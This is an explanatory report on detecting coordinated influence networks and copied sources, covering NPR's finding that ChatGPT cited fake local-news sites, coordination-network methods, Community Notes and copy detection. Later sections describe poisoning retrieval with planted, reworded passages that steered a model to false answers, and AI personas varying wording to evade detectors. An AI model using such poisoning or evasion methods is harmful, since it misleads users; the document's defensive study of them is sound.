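In October 2026 NPR found a case that checking the age of sources would have easily caught. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes a group of 37 websites promoting mostly Democratic candidates in that year's American elections. Ten posed as local news outlets, each devoted to one candidate for the House of Representatives. The Kalamazoo Beacon had published 16 stories, all about the Democrat Sean McCann. NPR could not find out who ran the sites, and the Democratic Party's House campaign committee denied involvement.

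Someone had set up all 37 sites on 15 September, registering all but one within eight minutes. Just over five weeks later, on 22 and 23 October, NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search, once each. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers. Gemini cited it in none, though it declined to answer seven questions. Google's first page of results didn't include the sites either, but at least one had appeared there earlier in the month, ranked above the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Google said it had found a policy violation and acted.

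The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini may therefore be due more to Google's removal of the sites than to better judgment by Gemini. After contacting OpenAI about the sites, NPR asked ChatGPT one of the questions five more times, and it cited the Kalamazoo Beacon every time.

These questions also fell into data voids. ChatGPT cited the network every time it was asked about five candidates for city councils in Michigan. There may be few other pages about these candidates, so a model that rejected every young site might have had little information about them.

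A registry lookup would have revealed the network but would not have shown that the stories were false. Most of the sites were openly partisan and linked to sources such as congressional voting records. ChatGPT's claim that McCann had the "most detailed published affordability plan" could be true. The eight-minute window is strong evidence of a single operator, so the 37 sites should count as one partisan source whose claims need checking.

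Some of the sites' other features are weaker evidence. Each had an llms.txt file, which lists a site's pages in a form AI systems can easily read. A researcher told NPR that most websites don't have one. But Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 such files and found that a plugin had produced two thirds of them, so many honest site owners may not know they have one.

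A fake think tank aimed at chatbots was easiest to detect from its publishing record. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026), its website published about 100 reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days; 73 of them appeared within two days, and none had a byline. An advertising firm had created the site, and the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The reports averaged over 5,000 words, so no small group of researchers could have written them that quickly. Spreading the reports over two years, or backdating them, would have hidden this clue from anyone who checked only the dates on the pages.

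### Honest sources are often new

Rejecting sources because they are new would exclude many valuable ones. Eliot Higgins launched the investigative website Bellingcat in mid-July 2014, days before a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine. Bellingcat traced the missile launcher to a Russian army brigade, and Dutch-led investigators reached the same conclusion in 2018. A rule that ignored sites less than a year old would have discarded Bellingcat's early work on the crash. Higgins had been analysing weapons in the Syrian war on an earlier blog since 2012, so checking the author's record would have been more useful than checking the domain's age.

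New local newsrooms have the same problem, especially where the old newspaper has closed and they may be the only source. *A right wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI* mentions the Mat-Su Sentinel, a young non-profit in Alaska that bought its local weekly to revive it. (The article's author sits on the board of a group that supports the Sentinel.) Honest publishers buy older titles too, so a change of owner is a reason to look at what the new owner publishes, but not evidence of deception.

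An employee who accuses her company of fraud has good reason to open a new account if her managers know her existing one. If genuine and fake whistleblowers are equally likely to open new accounts, the newness of an account has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not count against her. The account still gives readers little reason to trust her, so they have to rely mostly on documents or details that someone can check.

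A report from a new source usually deserves less weight, but its newness is seldom a reason to disbelieve the claim. In the first section's example, the websites' reports had a likelihood ratio of 2 (0.6 ÷ 0.3). Suppose a planted site would carry the claim with probability 0.6 whether or not it was true. If half of the new sites on the topic are planted, a report from one of the new sites has a ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.45, or 1.33. If nine in ten are planted, the ratio is 1.05. As with campaigns in general, the ratio falls below 1 only if planted sites favour false claims.

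When many accounts suddenly agree, the spread of their ages is more informative than the average age. Fifty witnesses to a fire would normally have accounts created over many years, with perhaps a few created on the day of the fire. If all fifty accounts were created on the same afternoon in March, it is much more likely that one operator runs them. Even a shared date can have an innocent explanation. In November 2024 the social network Bluesky was gaining about a million users a day, so many unconnected people there have the same creation date.

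## How networks of coordinated accounts are found

Accounts that one operator runs often share a creation date, and they also tend to repost the same posts, link to the same pages and use the same hashtags repeatedly. Two strangers may well share one link, but they are unlikely to share twenty obscure ones within minutes of each other. Researchers build coordination networks to find this kind of repetition.

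### The standard procedure

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general recipe that much later work follows:

1. Choose the accounts, leaving out those with too few actions to compare.
2. Choose an action that would look suspicious if two accounts kept sharing it.
3. Connect each account to the items it acted on, and give rare items more weight than popular ones.
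4. Compare the accounts in pairs, and link each pair with a weight that reflects how similar they are.
5. Remove the weak links.
6. Find the groups that are still connected.

For the second step, one toolkit described in *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) detects when accounts repost the same post, post identical or similar text, share the same link or reply to the same post. Most methods also require the two accounts to act within a short time of each other, though some ignore timing.

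Suppose five accounts each reposted four posts.

| Account | Posts it reposted |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| D | 1, 5, 6, 7 |
| E | 1, 6, 8, 9 |

Everyone reposted post 1, so a plain count of shared posts would link every pair. To avoid this, researchers often borrow a weight from search engines:

ln(number of accounts ÷ number that reposted the post)

Post 1 gets a weight of ln(5/5), or 0. Posts 2 and 3 get 0.51, posts that two accounts reposted get 0.92, and posts that only one account reposted get 1.61. The similarity of two accounts is the sum of the squared weights of the posts they both reposted, divided by the product of the two accounts' lengths. An account's length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of everything it reposted. For A and C this gives (0.26 + 0.26) ÷ (1.17 × 1.17), or 0.38.

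| Pair | Posts in common | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | 1.00 |
| A and C, B and C | 3 | 0.38 |
| C and D | 2 | 0.35 |
| D and E | 2 | 0.17 |
| All other pairs | 1 | 0 |

If we remove all links below 0.5, only A and B remain connected. With a cut-off of 0.36, C joins them, and with 0.3, D does too. The exact cut-off matters less in a large dataset. Posts 2 and 3 look fairly popular here because three of the five accounts shared them. If only those three accounts out of 10,000 had shared them, the similarity between A and C would rise to about 0.65, while the similarity between C and D would stay near 0.34.

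Pacheco and colleagues used high cut-offs in a study of posts about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation that disinformation campaigns had targeted. They dropped accounts with fewer than ten reposts and kept only the strongest 0.5% of links. This left separate groups that promoted and attacked the organisation. A high cut-off avoids many false accusations, but a rule that keeps a fixed share of links will always keep some, even if the accounts are all unrelated.

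Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*, argued for measuring degrees of coordination instead of sorting accounts into coordinated and uncoordinated ones. They took the 10,782 accounts that reposted most during the campaign and kept the statistically meaningful links between them, whether strong or weak. They then raised the minimum link strength step by step to see which groups held together. This shows how coordinated each group is and preserves loosely organised groups that a strict initial cut-off could remove.

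### Testing the method on known campaigns

Such a method is hard to test without a list of the accounts that took part in a campaign. South Korean court proceedings provided one when they made public the names of many accounts that the National Intelligence Service had used to pose as ordinary citizens during the 2012 presidential election. Franziska Keller, David Schoch and colleagues found in 2020 that traces of coordination distinguished these accounts from regular users better than the features of individual accounts did. In 2022 Schoch, Keller and colleagues studied the campaigns that Twitter had disclosed around the world. On average, 74% of a campaign's accounts had posted or reposted the same thing as another account in the campaign at nearly the same time, which was very rare among comparable ordinary users. The researchers think this is because people paid to post have little reason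 to be original, so they copy and paste, and because they work the same hours as their colleagues.

A detector that checks only one kind of action can miss a campaign that avoids it. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 detectors on 26 labelled campaigns and found that those that counted shared reposts failed on Iranian campaigns. The paper's own method keeps a separate layer of links for reposts, hashtags, mentions and web addresses, and searches for groups across all four. It gives two matching actions less weight the further apart in time they are, instead of using a fixed time window. It had the best average rank on a precision score that the researchers designed, and the second best across all six scores they used. The group that best matched a campaign usually consisted mostly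 of that campaign's accounts but left out many of its members.

TikTok poses different problems because reposting is relatively rare there and most content is video. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) examined 793,000 videos from August and September 2024 about the American election. Three signals revealed suspicious groups of accounts.

| Signal | What it found |
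|---|---|
| The same hashtags in the same order | 68 accounts in August, all with names that began with one candidate's name |
| Links to the same website | 16 accounts in August and 33 in September, promoting a film linked to another candidate |
| Posting within the same few minutes | Four groups in August, including sellers of both parties' merchandise and accounts that copied stock market videos |

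Similar transcripts, similar comments and use of the two features for building on someone else's video did not reveal coordination. Thousands of unconnected people reuse the same clip of a rally, so their transcripts match. Video replies identified a group, but its members were committed partisans who posted at different times and shared little except their politics.

Luceri and colleagues had no list of confirmed members to check against, so they inspected the groups by hand. The August accounts that used matching hashtags posted one after another, less than five minutes apart, and over a third of their videos had synthetic voices. This is strong evidence of common control but weaker evidence of deceit, since every account bore the candidate's name and every video had a "Team" watermark. At most, the accounts hid how few people ran them. A similar group in September looks more deceptive,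 because 21 of its 68 accounts had automatically generated names, and many had empty profiles and inflated follower counts.

### How much similarity would chance produce?

Active users of the same platform often act alike by chance, so a detector needs an estimate of how often unconnected accounts do this. Earlier studies had suggested that some governments coordinated their influence operations with one another. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) added ordinary accounts that had discussed the same subjects for comparison, and found no statistically significant evidence of coordination between any pair of states they analysed.

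Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, went further and tested every pair of accounts that had acted on the same item. They calculated p, the probability that two independent accounts would have acted so close together in time, and gave the pair the score

−ln p − 1

The score averages 0 for independent accounts and rises as coincidence becomes a worse explanation. The paper then derives how high the scores within a group must be for anyone to detect it. For 100 coordinated accounts among 10,000, its formulas imply that known fast tests work once the average score reaches about 1, which corresponds to a typical p of about 0.14. A group of 20 must be far more conspicuous, with an average score of about 5.3 and a typical p of about 0.002. More exhaustive searches might detect weaker signals, but they quickly become too slow to run.

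The results also depend heavily on the definition of chance. The researchers tried four definitions on the 26 labelled campaigns. The last column below shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match.

| What the test keeps when it shuffles the times | Networks in which detection should be easy | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the period the data cover | 84% | 0.36 |
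| Each account's active period | 81% | 0.40 |
| Each account's daily routine | 54% | 0.24 |
| Each post's or hashtag's own rise and fall | 36% | 0.18 |

The definitions that don't account for daily routines and viral posts did best at finding the campaigns, but they also made ordinary accounts look coordinated. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the benchmark overstates how well these definitions work. The labelled accounts made little attempt to blend in with normal timing, perhaps because the platform never caught those that did. The last definition may work better than its results suggest, since many posts in the data had only two people sharing them, which leaves nothing to compare the pair's timing with.

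A tight cluster is poor evidence of coordination by itself. With the daily-routine definition, the theory predicted that detection would be impossible in 51 networks. In 47 of them, a search still found a group that was significantly denser than chance, but the median F1 was zero. Pooling all seven kinds of action did not solve this. In theory, seven equally strong and independent signals should let a detector find a group whose signal is only 38% as strong as a single signal would need to be. But most pairs of accounts shared only one or two kinds of action, and typically 4% to 22% of the accounts the method flagged belonged to the campaign. This favours keeping the kinds of action in separate layers, as the 2025 method does, over pooling them.

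### Coordination without deceit

Even a perfect method for detecting coordination would not show whether the accounts were deceptive. Pacheco and colleagues say that their method doesn't reveal intent or authenticity. One of the largest groups they found, 404 accounts on a single day in October 2018, had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. People who let an app post for them may believe everything it posts. In another group, the evidence of deceit came from the names and the fundraising: six accounts passed around names such as @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, kept changing sides, and appeared to be raising money from both.

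The most tightly coordinated group that Nizzoli and colleagues found in the British election was protesting against a retrospective tax charge. Women who had lost out when the state pension age rose were also highly coordinated. The accounts' scores on a bot detector were almost unrelated to how coordinated they were.

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested whether a classifier could separate campaigns from legitimate communities. They compared members of the US Congress, British MPs, academic security researchers and a random set of users with ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed mostly to states. For each campaign and community, they built six coordination networks per day or week and described each network by seven numbers, such as how many accounts it had and how many links each account had.

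| Test, using weekly networks | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later activity of campaigns it had trained on | 99% | 98% | 0.98 |
| Unseen campaigns, three legitimate examples for each | 60% | 88% | 0.71 |
| Unseen campaigns, nine legitimate examples for each | 28% | 72% | 0.40 |

The high score in the first row therefore reflects how well the classifier recognised familiar campaigns. For the last row, the classifier was also trained on fewer campaigns, so the greater share of legitimate activity explains only part of the drop in score. Detection is harder still on real platforms. The figures in the second row imply that the classifier flagged roughly 20% to 30% of legitimate activity. At that rate, if one community in 100 were a campaign, fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct.

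Some of the errors came from politicians responding to the same public event with the same hashtags. The classifier mistook members of Congress for a coordinated campaign around the 2019 State of the Union address and a declaration of national emergency, and it made the same mistake with members of Parliament on Remembrance Sunday. But of the ten days it most often got wrong, only these three had an obvious event behind them, and the other seven were fairly quiet.

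Vargas and colleagues expected activists to look similar to campaigns, but they did not test activists or fan groups. Later papers sometimes still describe this as a failure to tell campaigns from those groups. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025) review earlier work and say that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited ones in separating authentic from inauthentic, or harmless from harmful. Their new finding, from data on the 2019 British election, is that coordinated accounts reposted sooner than others and brought in slightly more people, which an effective group of volunteers would also hope to do.

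Protesters agree on hashtags in advance to get noticed. When Pacheco and colleagues applied their method to posts about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they found groups on both sides that kept posting the same pictures. K-pop fans organised in much the same way in June 2020, when they flooded the hashtag #WhiteLivesMatter with videos of their favourite singers to drown out racist posts. Emergency volunteers may look the most suspicious. After the 2010 Haiti earthquake, researchers in Colorado proposed a format called Tweak the Tweet, with fixed hashtags for needs, places and contact details, and volunteers used it to rewrite other people's pleas for help. A detector that looks for identical hashtag sequences would probably have flagged these volunteers.

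Analysts who read the posts can often make a reasonable guess about whether a group is coordinating openly or in secret. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) describes 11 coordinated groups, several of which looked like open organising under a known name. Others posted almost nothing original, copied from templates and heavily reposted a few targets, which suggested hidden coordination. The study concludes that these signals can't settle whether the coordination is hidden. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, propose asking separately whether the content was made with little care for evidence, whether the accounts are fake, whether they coordinate, and whether they conceal what they are doing. They add that people under repressive governments may have good reason to hide their names.

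How much this limit matters depends on what the burst of agreement is used to show, as with the comments on gas appliances in California. Evidence of coordination is enough to discount agreement on a factual claim. But if the question is how many people support a cause, an analyst also needs to know whether the supporters are real, and can't tell that from the network alone.

### When people who usually disagree agree

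The same kind of data can also show which agreement deserves extra weight. Community Notes, a system on X, lets volunteers write short corrections to posts, called notes, and rate each other's. It selects notes that are liked by people who usually disagree, whereas a coordination network is used to find accounts that agree unusually often.

Stefan Wojcik, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues described the scoring in 2022, when the system was called Birdwatch. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The model predicts each rating as

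overall average + user's intercept + note's intercept + (user's factor × note's factor)

The user's intercept measures how generously she rates notes. The factors place users and notes on a scale of viewpoint that the model learns from the ratings alone, without anyone labelling users as left or right. When a user and a note are on the same side, the product of their factors is positive, which raises the rating the model predicts she will give. The note's intercept is the approval that viewpoint and generosity don't explain. In the 2022 version, a note generally needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear under a post.

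The model chooses the values that best fit the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty was five times as heavy for intercepts as for factors, so the model attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible.

Suppose 90 raters have a factor of 1 and 10 have a factor of −1. All are equally generous, the overall average is 0.2, and we ignore the penalty.

| Note | Helpful, larger camp | Helpful, smaller camp | Helpful, all raters | Note's factor | Note's intercept |
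|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |

The first note wins a plain vote but fails the threshold, while the second passes. If another 900 people from the larger camp approved of the first note, its intercept would still be 0.3, so like-minded raters can't get a note past the threshold by numbers alone. This roughly automates Tucker's demand for variety among those who agree.

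There is good evidence that the notes help when they appear. In Twitter's own experiments, people who saw a note were 20% to 40% less likely to agree with the substance of a potentially misleading post. A team that checked 205 notes about Covid vaccines in 2024 judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. In 2025 Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that a note cut later reposts by about 46%. Reposts over a post's whole life fell much less, because most sharing had usually happened before the note arrived.

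Delay is a serious weakness during a sudden burst, when few people have rated anything yet. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found no significant fall in overall engagement with misleading posts after the system was introduced, and they also blamed delay. Many good notes never appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election that had accurate notes, and found that X was not showing the notes to all users on 74% of the posts. A true correction can fail simply because one side dislikes it, and a falsehood can pass if both sides believe it.

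Coordinated raters can exploit this. In simulations from 2025, Bao Tran Truong and colleagues found that a hostile minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes it targeted. An operator could also have some accounts rate like one camp and some like the other for months, then have both groups approve the same note. The model infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, so it would count this as agreement across a divide. The swarms that Schroeder and colleagues worry about would exploit the same weakness by planting one story in unrelated communities.

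### Personas that vary their wording and timing

A language model can write a thousand versions of a message, which defeats a search for identical text, but posts by AI-run personas may still be similar. In the simulations of *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), AI agents that ran an influence operation wrote posts with an average similarity of 0.89 when they only shared a goal, 0.90 when they knew who their teammates were, and 0.91 when they made decisions together. In every case, the similarity was significantly higher than for ordinary agents. An operator who gave each persona its own style might get a different result.

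Some evidence from real TikTok accounts suggests that varying one trace doesn't do much to hide a network while another stays regular. The 68 accounts from August used at least nine kinds of synthetic voice. In September, a group that supported the same candidate used a shorter list of hashtags in a slightly different order. The search for identical sequences found only 38% of its members, but the timing signal found the rest because the members posted within minutes of each other.

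An operator who varied both at once would leave a detector with much less evidence. Someone promoting a website still has to link to it, and Pacheco and colleagues expected even paraphrased posts to keep their target hashtags. But a persona that only has to repeat a claim needs neither a link nor a hashtag, so its posts share only the claim, as the posts of sincere people who agree would. Researchers largely do not know how well current detectors handle this, because the labelled campaigns they test on mostly come from accounts that platforms have already caught.

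### What an AI assistant can see

These methods need a history of each account's actions, and access to that history is very uneven.

| Evidence | Platform | Outside researcher | AI assistant with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each account did before | Everything | Samples, if the platform allows it | A few public pages at most |
| Time of each action | To the second, including deleted posts | Often to the second | Often only a date |
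| Devices, network addresses and payments | Much of it | Almost never | No |
| Wording and links | Everything | For the sample | For the pages it fetches |
| Community Notes ratings | Everything | X publishes them under coded names | Usually only the finished note |

Even specialists run into gaps. Luceri and colleagues could not study reposts on TikTok because the platform gave researchers too little access to them.

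An assistant that fetches ten pages on a breaking story typically sees each author once. In the toy example, it would know only that A, B and C had all shared post 2, and three strangers could have done the same. Pacheco and colleagues would have discarded all three accounts for lack of data. The assistant can't build a coordination network from this, and it shouldn't tell a user that accounts are coordinated merely because they agree.

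A model's developer could do more than the model itself to detect coordination. A company that runs a search engine keeps copies of pages over time, so it could record which sites repeatedly publish the same stories within hours of each other and give the model that record with the search results. Pacheco and two co-authors have used similar text published within short periods to find networks of websites that posed as independent news sources. The developer could also record which outlets normally contradict each other, so that the model can recognise when opponents agree. An agent that collects reports from other AI agents can see more than either the model or its developer, because it can log every page those agents read and every message they exchange.

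## Telling copies from independent reports

An assistant that can't see how accounts are connected can still compare the text of its search results. Shared wording or mistakes suggest that pages have a common origin.

### Matching the wording

The standard way to find near-duplicates is to break each document into short, overlapping word sequences. The sentence "the mayor resigned on Friday after the audit found missing funds" has nine three-word sequences, from "the mayor resigned" to "found missing funds". The overlap score of two documents, known as Jaccard similarity, is

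sequences in both documents ÷ sequences in either document

If another site changes "Friday" to "Monday", three of the nine sequences change. The two versions then share six of twelve distinct sequences, which gives a score of 0.5. In a 300-word article, the same change would give a score of about 0.98.

Comparing every pair of documents in a large collection is infeasible, as *PUFFER* (2026) points out. A collection of 300,000 documents has about 45 billion pairs. A 1997 method called MinHash avoids most of this work. A hash function turns each word sequence in a document into a random-looking number, and MinHash keeps only the smallest. Two documents get the same smallest number if the sequence that produced it appears in both, and the probability of this equals their overlap score. With 64 hash functions, the share of smallest numbers that match estimates the score with a typical error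 of about 0.06.

*SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web pages, divides the 64 numbers into 16 groups of four and compares two documents in full only if all four numbers match in at least one group. Pairs with a score of 0.8 almost always pass this screen, while pairs with a score of 0.2 pass about 2.5% of the time. The full comparison then keeps pairs that score at least 0.8.

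Partial copying often falls below such a threshold. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a collection of old Polish texts from which the developers had removed near-duplicates. They then checked 2,944 sampled documents and found that at least half the content of 180 of them still appeared in the part of the collection used for training. A news article that reprints a whole press release and adds four times as much original reporting would score 0.2 against the release. Measuring how much of the shorter text appears in the longer one would detect the copying.

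Reworded copies are harder to detect. "An audit turned up missing money, so the mayor quit on Friday" shares no three-word sequence with the original sentence. So while a high overlap score is good evidence that two reports drew on the same document, a low score is only weak evidence that they are independent.

### Shared mistakes

A reworded copy often keeps the original's mistakes. Because independent sources seldom make the same mistakes, *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses shared mistakes to detect copying between databases.

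Their formula needs four assumptions. In their main test, they assumed that a source working alone is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, that a copier copies 80% of its answers, and that any two sources start with a 20% chance of being linked by copying. The table shows what each question adds to the evidence under these assumptions.

| What the two sources do | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Odds of copying multiply by |
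|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same true answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Give the same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Give different answers | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

Suppose two websites answer the same twelve questions. They agree on ten correct answers and differ on the other two. The odds of copying are 1/4 × 1.2¹⁰ × 0.2², or about 0.06, which is a probability of 6%. If one of the ten shared answers is wrong, the odds become 1/4 × 1.2⁹ × 400 × 0.2², or about 21, and the probability rises to 95%.

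This calculation requires knowing which answers are true, which is what the reader is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues illustrate their solution with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right about all five scientists. Sources 4 and 5 copied from source 3, and source 5 made an error in copying.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Sources 3 and 4 | Source 5 |
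|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UCI | AT&T | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gets three of the five wrong. The algorithm estimates which sources copy, gives likely copies less weight, picks the best-supported answers, and then uses those answers to estimate the copying again. At first it estimates an 87% chance that sources 1 and 2 are linked, because they agree on three answers. Once it has provisional answers, it lowers that figure to 18%, because the two sources share only true ones. The estimated chance of links among sources 3, 4 and 5 stays at 97% or more. Giving likely copies less weight corrects every answer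 except Carey's, and giving more weight to sources with higher estimated accuracy corrects that one too.

The algorithm still gives likely copies some weight, because a suspected copier may have found the answer independently. If three sources agree and each pair has a 40% chance of being linked, their votes count for 1, 0.68 and 0.46, or 2.14 in total.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists from 877 online bookshops and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote was right for 71 books. Discounting copies raised this to 83, weighting shops by accuracy as well raised it to 87, and also allowing for similar spellings raised it to 89. Being copied often was not a sign of quality, since a vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right for 58 books.

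Copying was easier to detect among the bookshops because many of them listed the same books, whereas most accounts in a burst of agreement may have made only one comparable claim. A shared mistake is also stronger evidence of copying when many other mistakes were possible. If a question has only one wrong answer, as a yes-or-no question does, a shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 4 instead of 400. The false name in the Southport case was much stronger evidence because thousands of other names were possible. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the method also becomes ineffective when the copied source is accurate, because there are few mistakes to share.

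AI models often violate the assumption that independent sources make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two closely related models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong, on a test where random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Two AI agents can therefore make the same mistake without seeing each other's work. Their agreement should count for less, even though it doesn't show that one copied the other.

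### Why reports alone can't settle the matter

Bara asks what any method could achieve by looking only at the reports. His starting point is a definition of a report that adds nothing. If R stands for the reports a reader has already counted, Z for a new report and Θ for the truth, then Z adds no information when

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already knows R would learn about the truth from Z, on average. It is zero when the likelihood ratio for Z, given R, is 1 for every possible value of Z. This condition extends Goldman's test for a blind follower to any number of earlier reports.

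Bara calls such a report an "epistemic Sybil extension", after Sybil attacks, in which one participant in a computer network poses as many. The definition covers honest summaries as well as fakes, regardless of wording. Whether a report fits it depends on what the reader already has. A faithful summary of an audit adds nothing for someone who has read the audit, but may add a great deal for someone who hasn't.

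The main theorem uses two reports that each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. Both say yes, and the two answers started out equally likely. If the second report is a copy, the probability of yes is 70%. If the reports are independent, it is

0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845

The reader sees the same two reports whether the second is a copy or independent, so any fixed rule must give the same answer in both cases. Even the best compromise, about 77%, is seven percentage points too high if the second report is a copy and seven too low if it is independent. No rule based only on such reports can both ignore every copy and give independent confirmation its full weight.

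Comparing texts is still useful despite the theorem. If the reader knows that half of all such pairs are copies, the correct probability is about 75%, and that answer will be well calibrated over many pairs. Longer reports may also contain shared mistakes that make copying much more likely than independence. The theorem rules out only a guaranteed way to tell copies from independent reports, because some copies and some independent reports look the same.

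Bara also proves more generally that the combined reports of people who share a source can't contain more information about the truth than the source does. This limit is harder to apply to AI models, because a model asked only to paraphrase a document may correct it using knowledge from training, so its paraphrase draws on more than one source.

### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's quarterly revenue from three figures in the memo. The memos were slightly wrong about the revenue, and the model often made arithmetic mistakes.

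For each of 300 companies, Bara took between 1 and 32 estimates from the same memo and combined them into a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. When the calculation treated the estimates as independent, the range contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time with one estimate, but only 26.3% of the time with 32. The additional estimates made the range much narrower but hardly improved the accuracy of the combined estimate.

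A calculation that allowed for the shared memo did much better, with coverage between 85.0% and 94.0%. It was still overconfident because it treated errors in repeated readings of the memo as independent, when their correlation was about 0.72. Also allowing for this correlation raised coverage to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara added this correction after seeing the simpler calculation fail, but estimated the correlation from a separate set of companies.

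Using Bara's estimates, a single reading has a typical error of 87, for companies whose revenue averages 500. If the reading errors were independent, endless rereading would reduce this to 50, the memo's own error. With correlated errors, rereading can't reduce it below about 79. Asking the same model to read a document again is therefore a poor substitute for finding another document.

When 16 estimates came from one memo, the calculation that assumed independence had 40.0% coverage. When they came from 16 separate memos, it had 92.7% coverage, the same as the calculation that accounted for their sources. The number of reports was therefore not itself the problem.

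Another experiment tested whether software could tell which reports came from the same memo by grouping those with similar explanations. Each company had four reports, drawn from either one memo or four. Independently of the number of memos, Bara replaced the explanations with text in similar or different wording and left the estimates unchanged. Different wording raised the average number of groups by 1.43, while going from one memo to four raised it by only 0.04. Whatever similarity threshold Bara chose, the software either merged at least 85% of the pairs it should have split or split at least 85% of the pairs it should have merged.

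This result follows partly from the experiment's design. The replacement text described the task only in general terms, so it contained no trace of the memo for the software to find. The experiment shows how badly grouping by wording can fail, but not how often it would fail on ordinary news. Software that also compared the revenue estimates might have done better, because estimates from the same memo share its error.

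### What filters catch, and at what cost

Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested filters on planted passages written to look like separate sources. Each group contained six passages supporting the same false answer. The passages were nearly identical in some groups and worded differently in others.

A word-overlap filter caught every group of near-identical passages and none of the differently worded ones. An embedding filter, which turns each passage into a list of numbers and compares passages by meaning, could catch both kinds, but it also flagged some pairs of legitimate passages on the same topic.

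| Similarity needed to flag a match | Near-identical groups caught | Differently worded groups caught | Legitimate pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The middle row is a worse compromise than it looks because each search compares many pairs of pages. Ten honest pages on one topic form 45 pairs, so a filter that flags 1.8% of them would make about 0.8 false matches per search on average. The loosest setting would make more than five. A filter that only lowers the weight of matching pages may do little harm, but one that deletes them will often remove independent confirmation. A third filter, which looked for text that a small language model can easily predict, caught 99% of the differently worded groups. However, Lee and Kim give no false-alarm rate for it, and ordinary fluent writing is also predictable.

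Lee and Kim also gave one model, Qwen2.5-72B, the six planted passages alongside two that supported the right answer and two others. It gave the planted answer 4.0% of the time when the planted passages were near-identical and 22.8% when their wording varied. It answered correctly only 16.4% and 19.2% of the time, respectively. With near-identical passages, it more often declined to answer or gave another wrong answer. So a filter that stops only near-identical text removes the less persuasive kind of repetition. Lee and Kim tested one older model with a mix of passages they fixed in advance, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current chatbots.

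### What provenance records could add

Provenance is the record of where a report came from, including any earlier reports it was derived from. With a complete record, a program doesn't have to guess from the text whether one report copied another. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes the basic procedure of following each report's links back to earlier reports until none remain. Five summaries of one interview then lead back to the same origin. But a missing link can make a copy look original, and most web pages don't list everything their authors read.

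Even when the links are visible, many models make little use of them. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave twelve models sets of pages about invented subjects. Each set had two versions that differed only in two citations. In one version the pages traced back to a single origin, and in the other they traced back to two independent ones. The table shows how many claims out of 100 some of the models presented as established.

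| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
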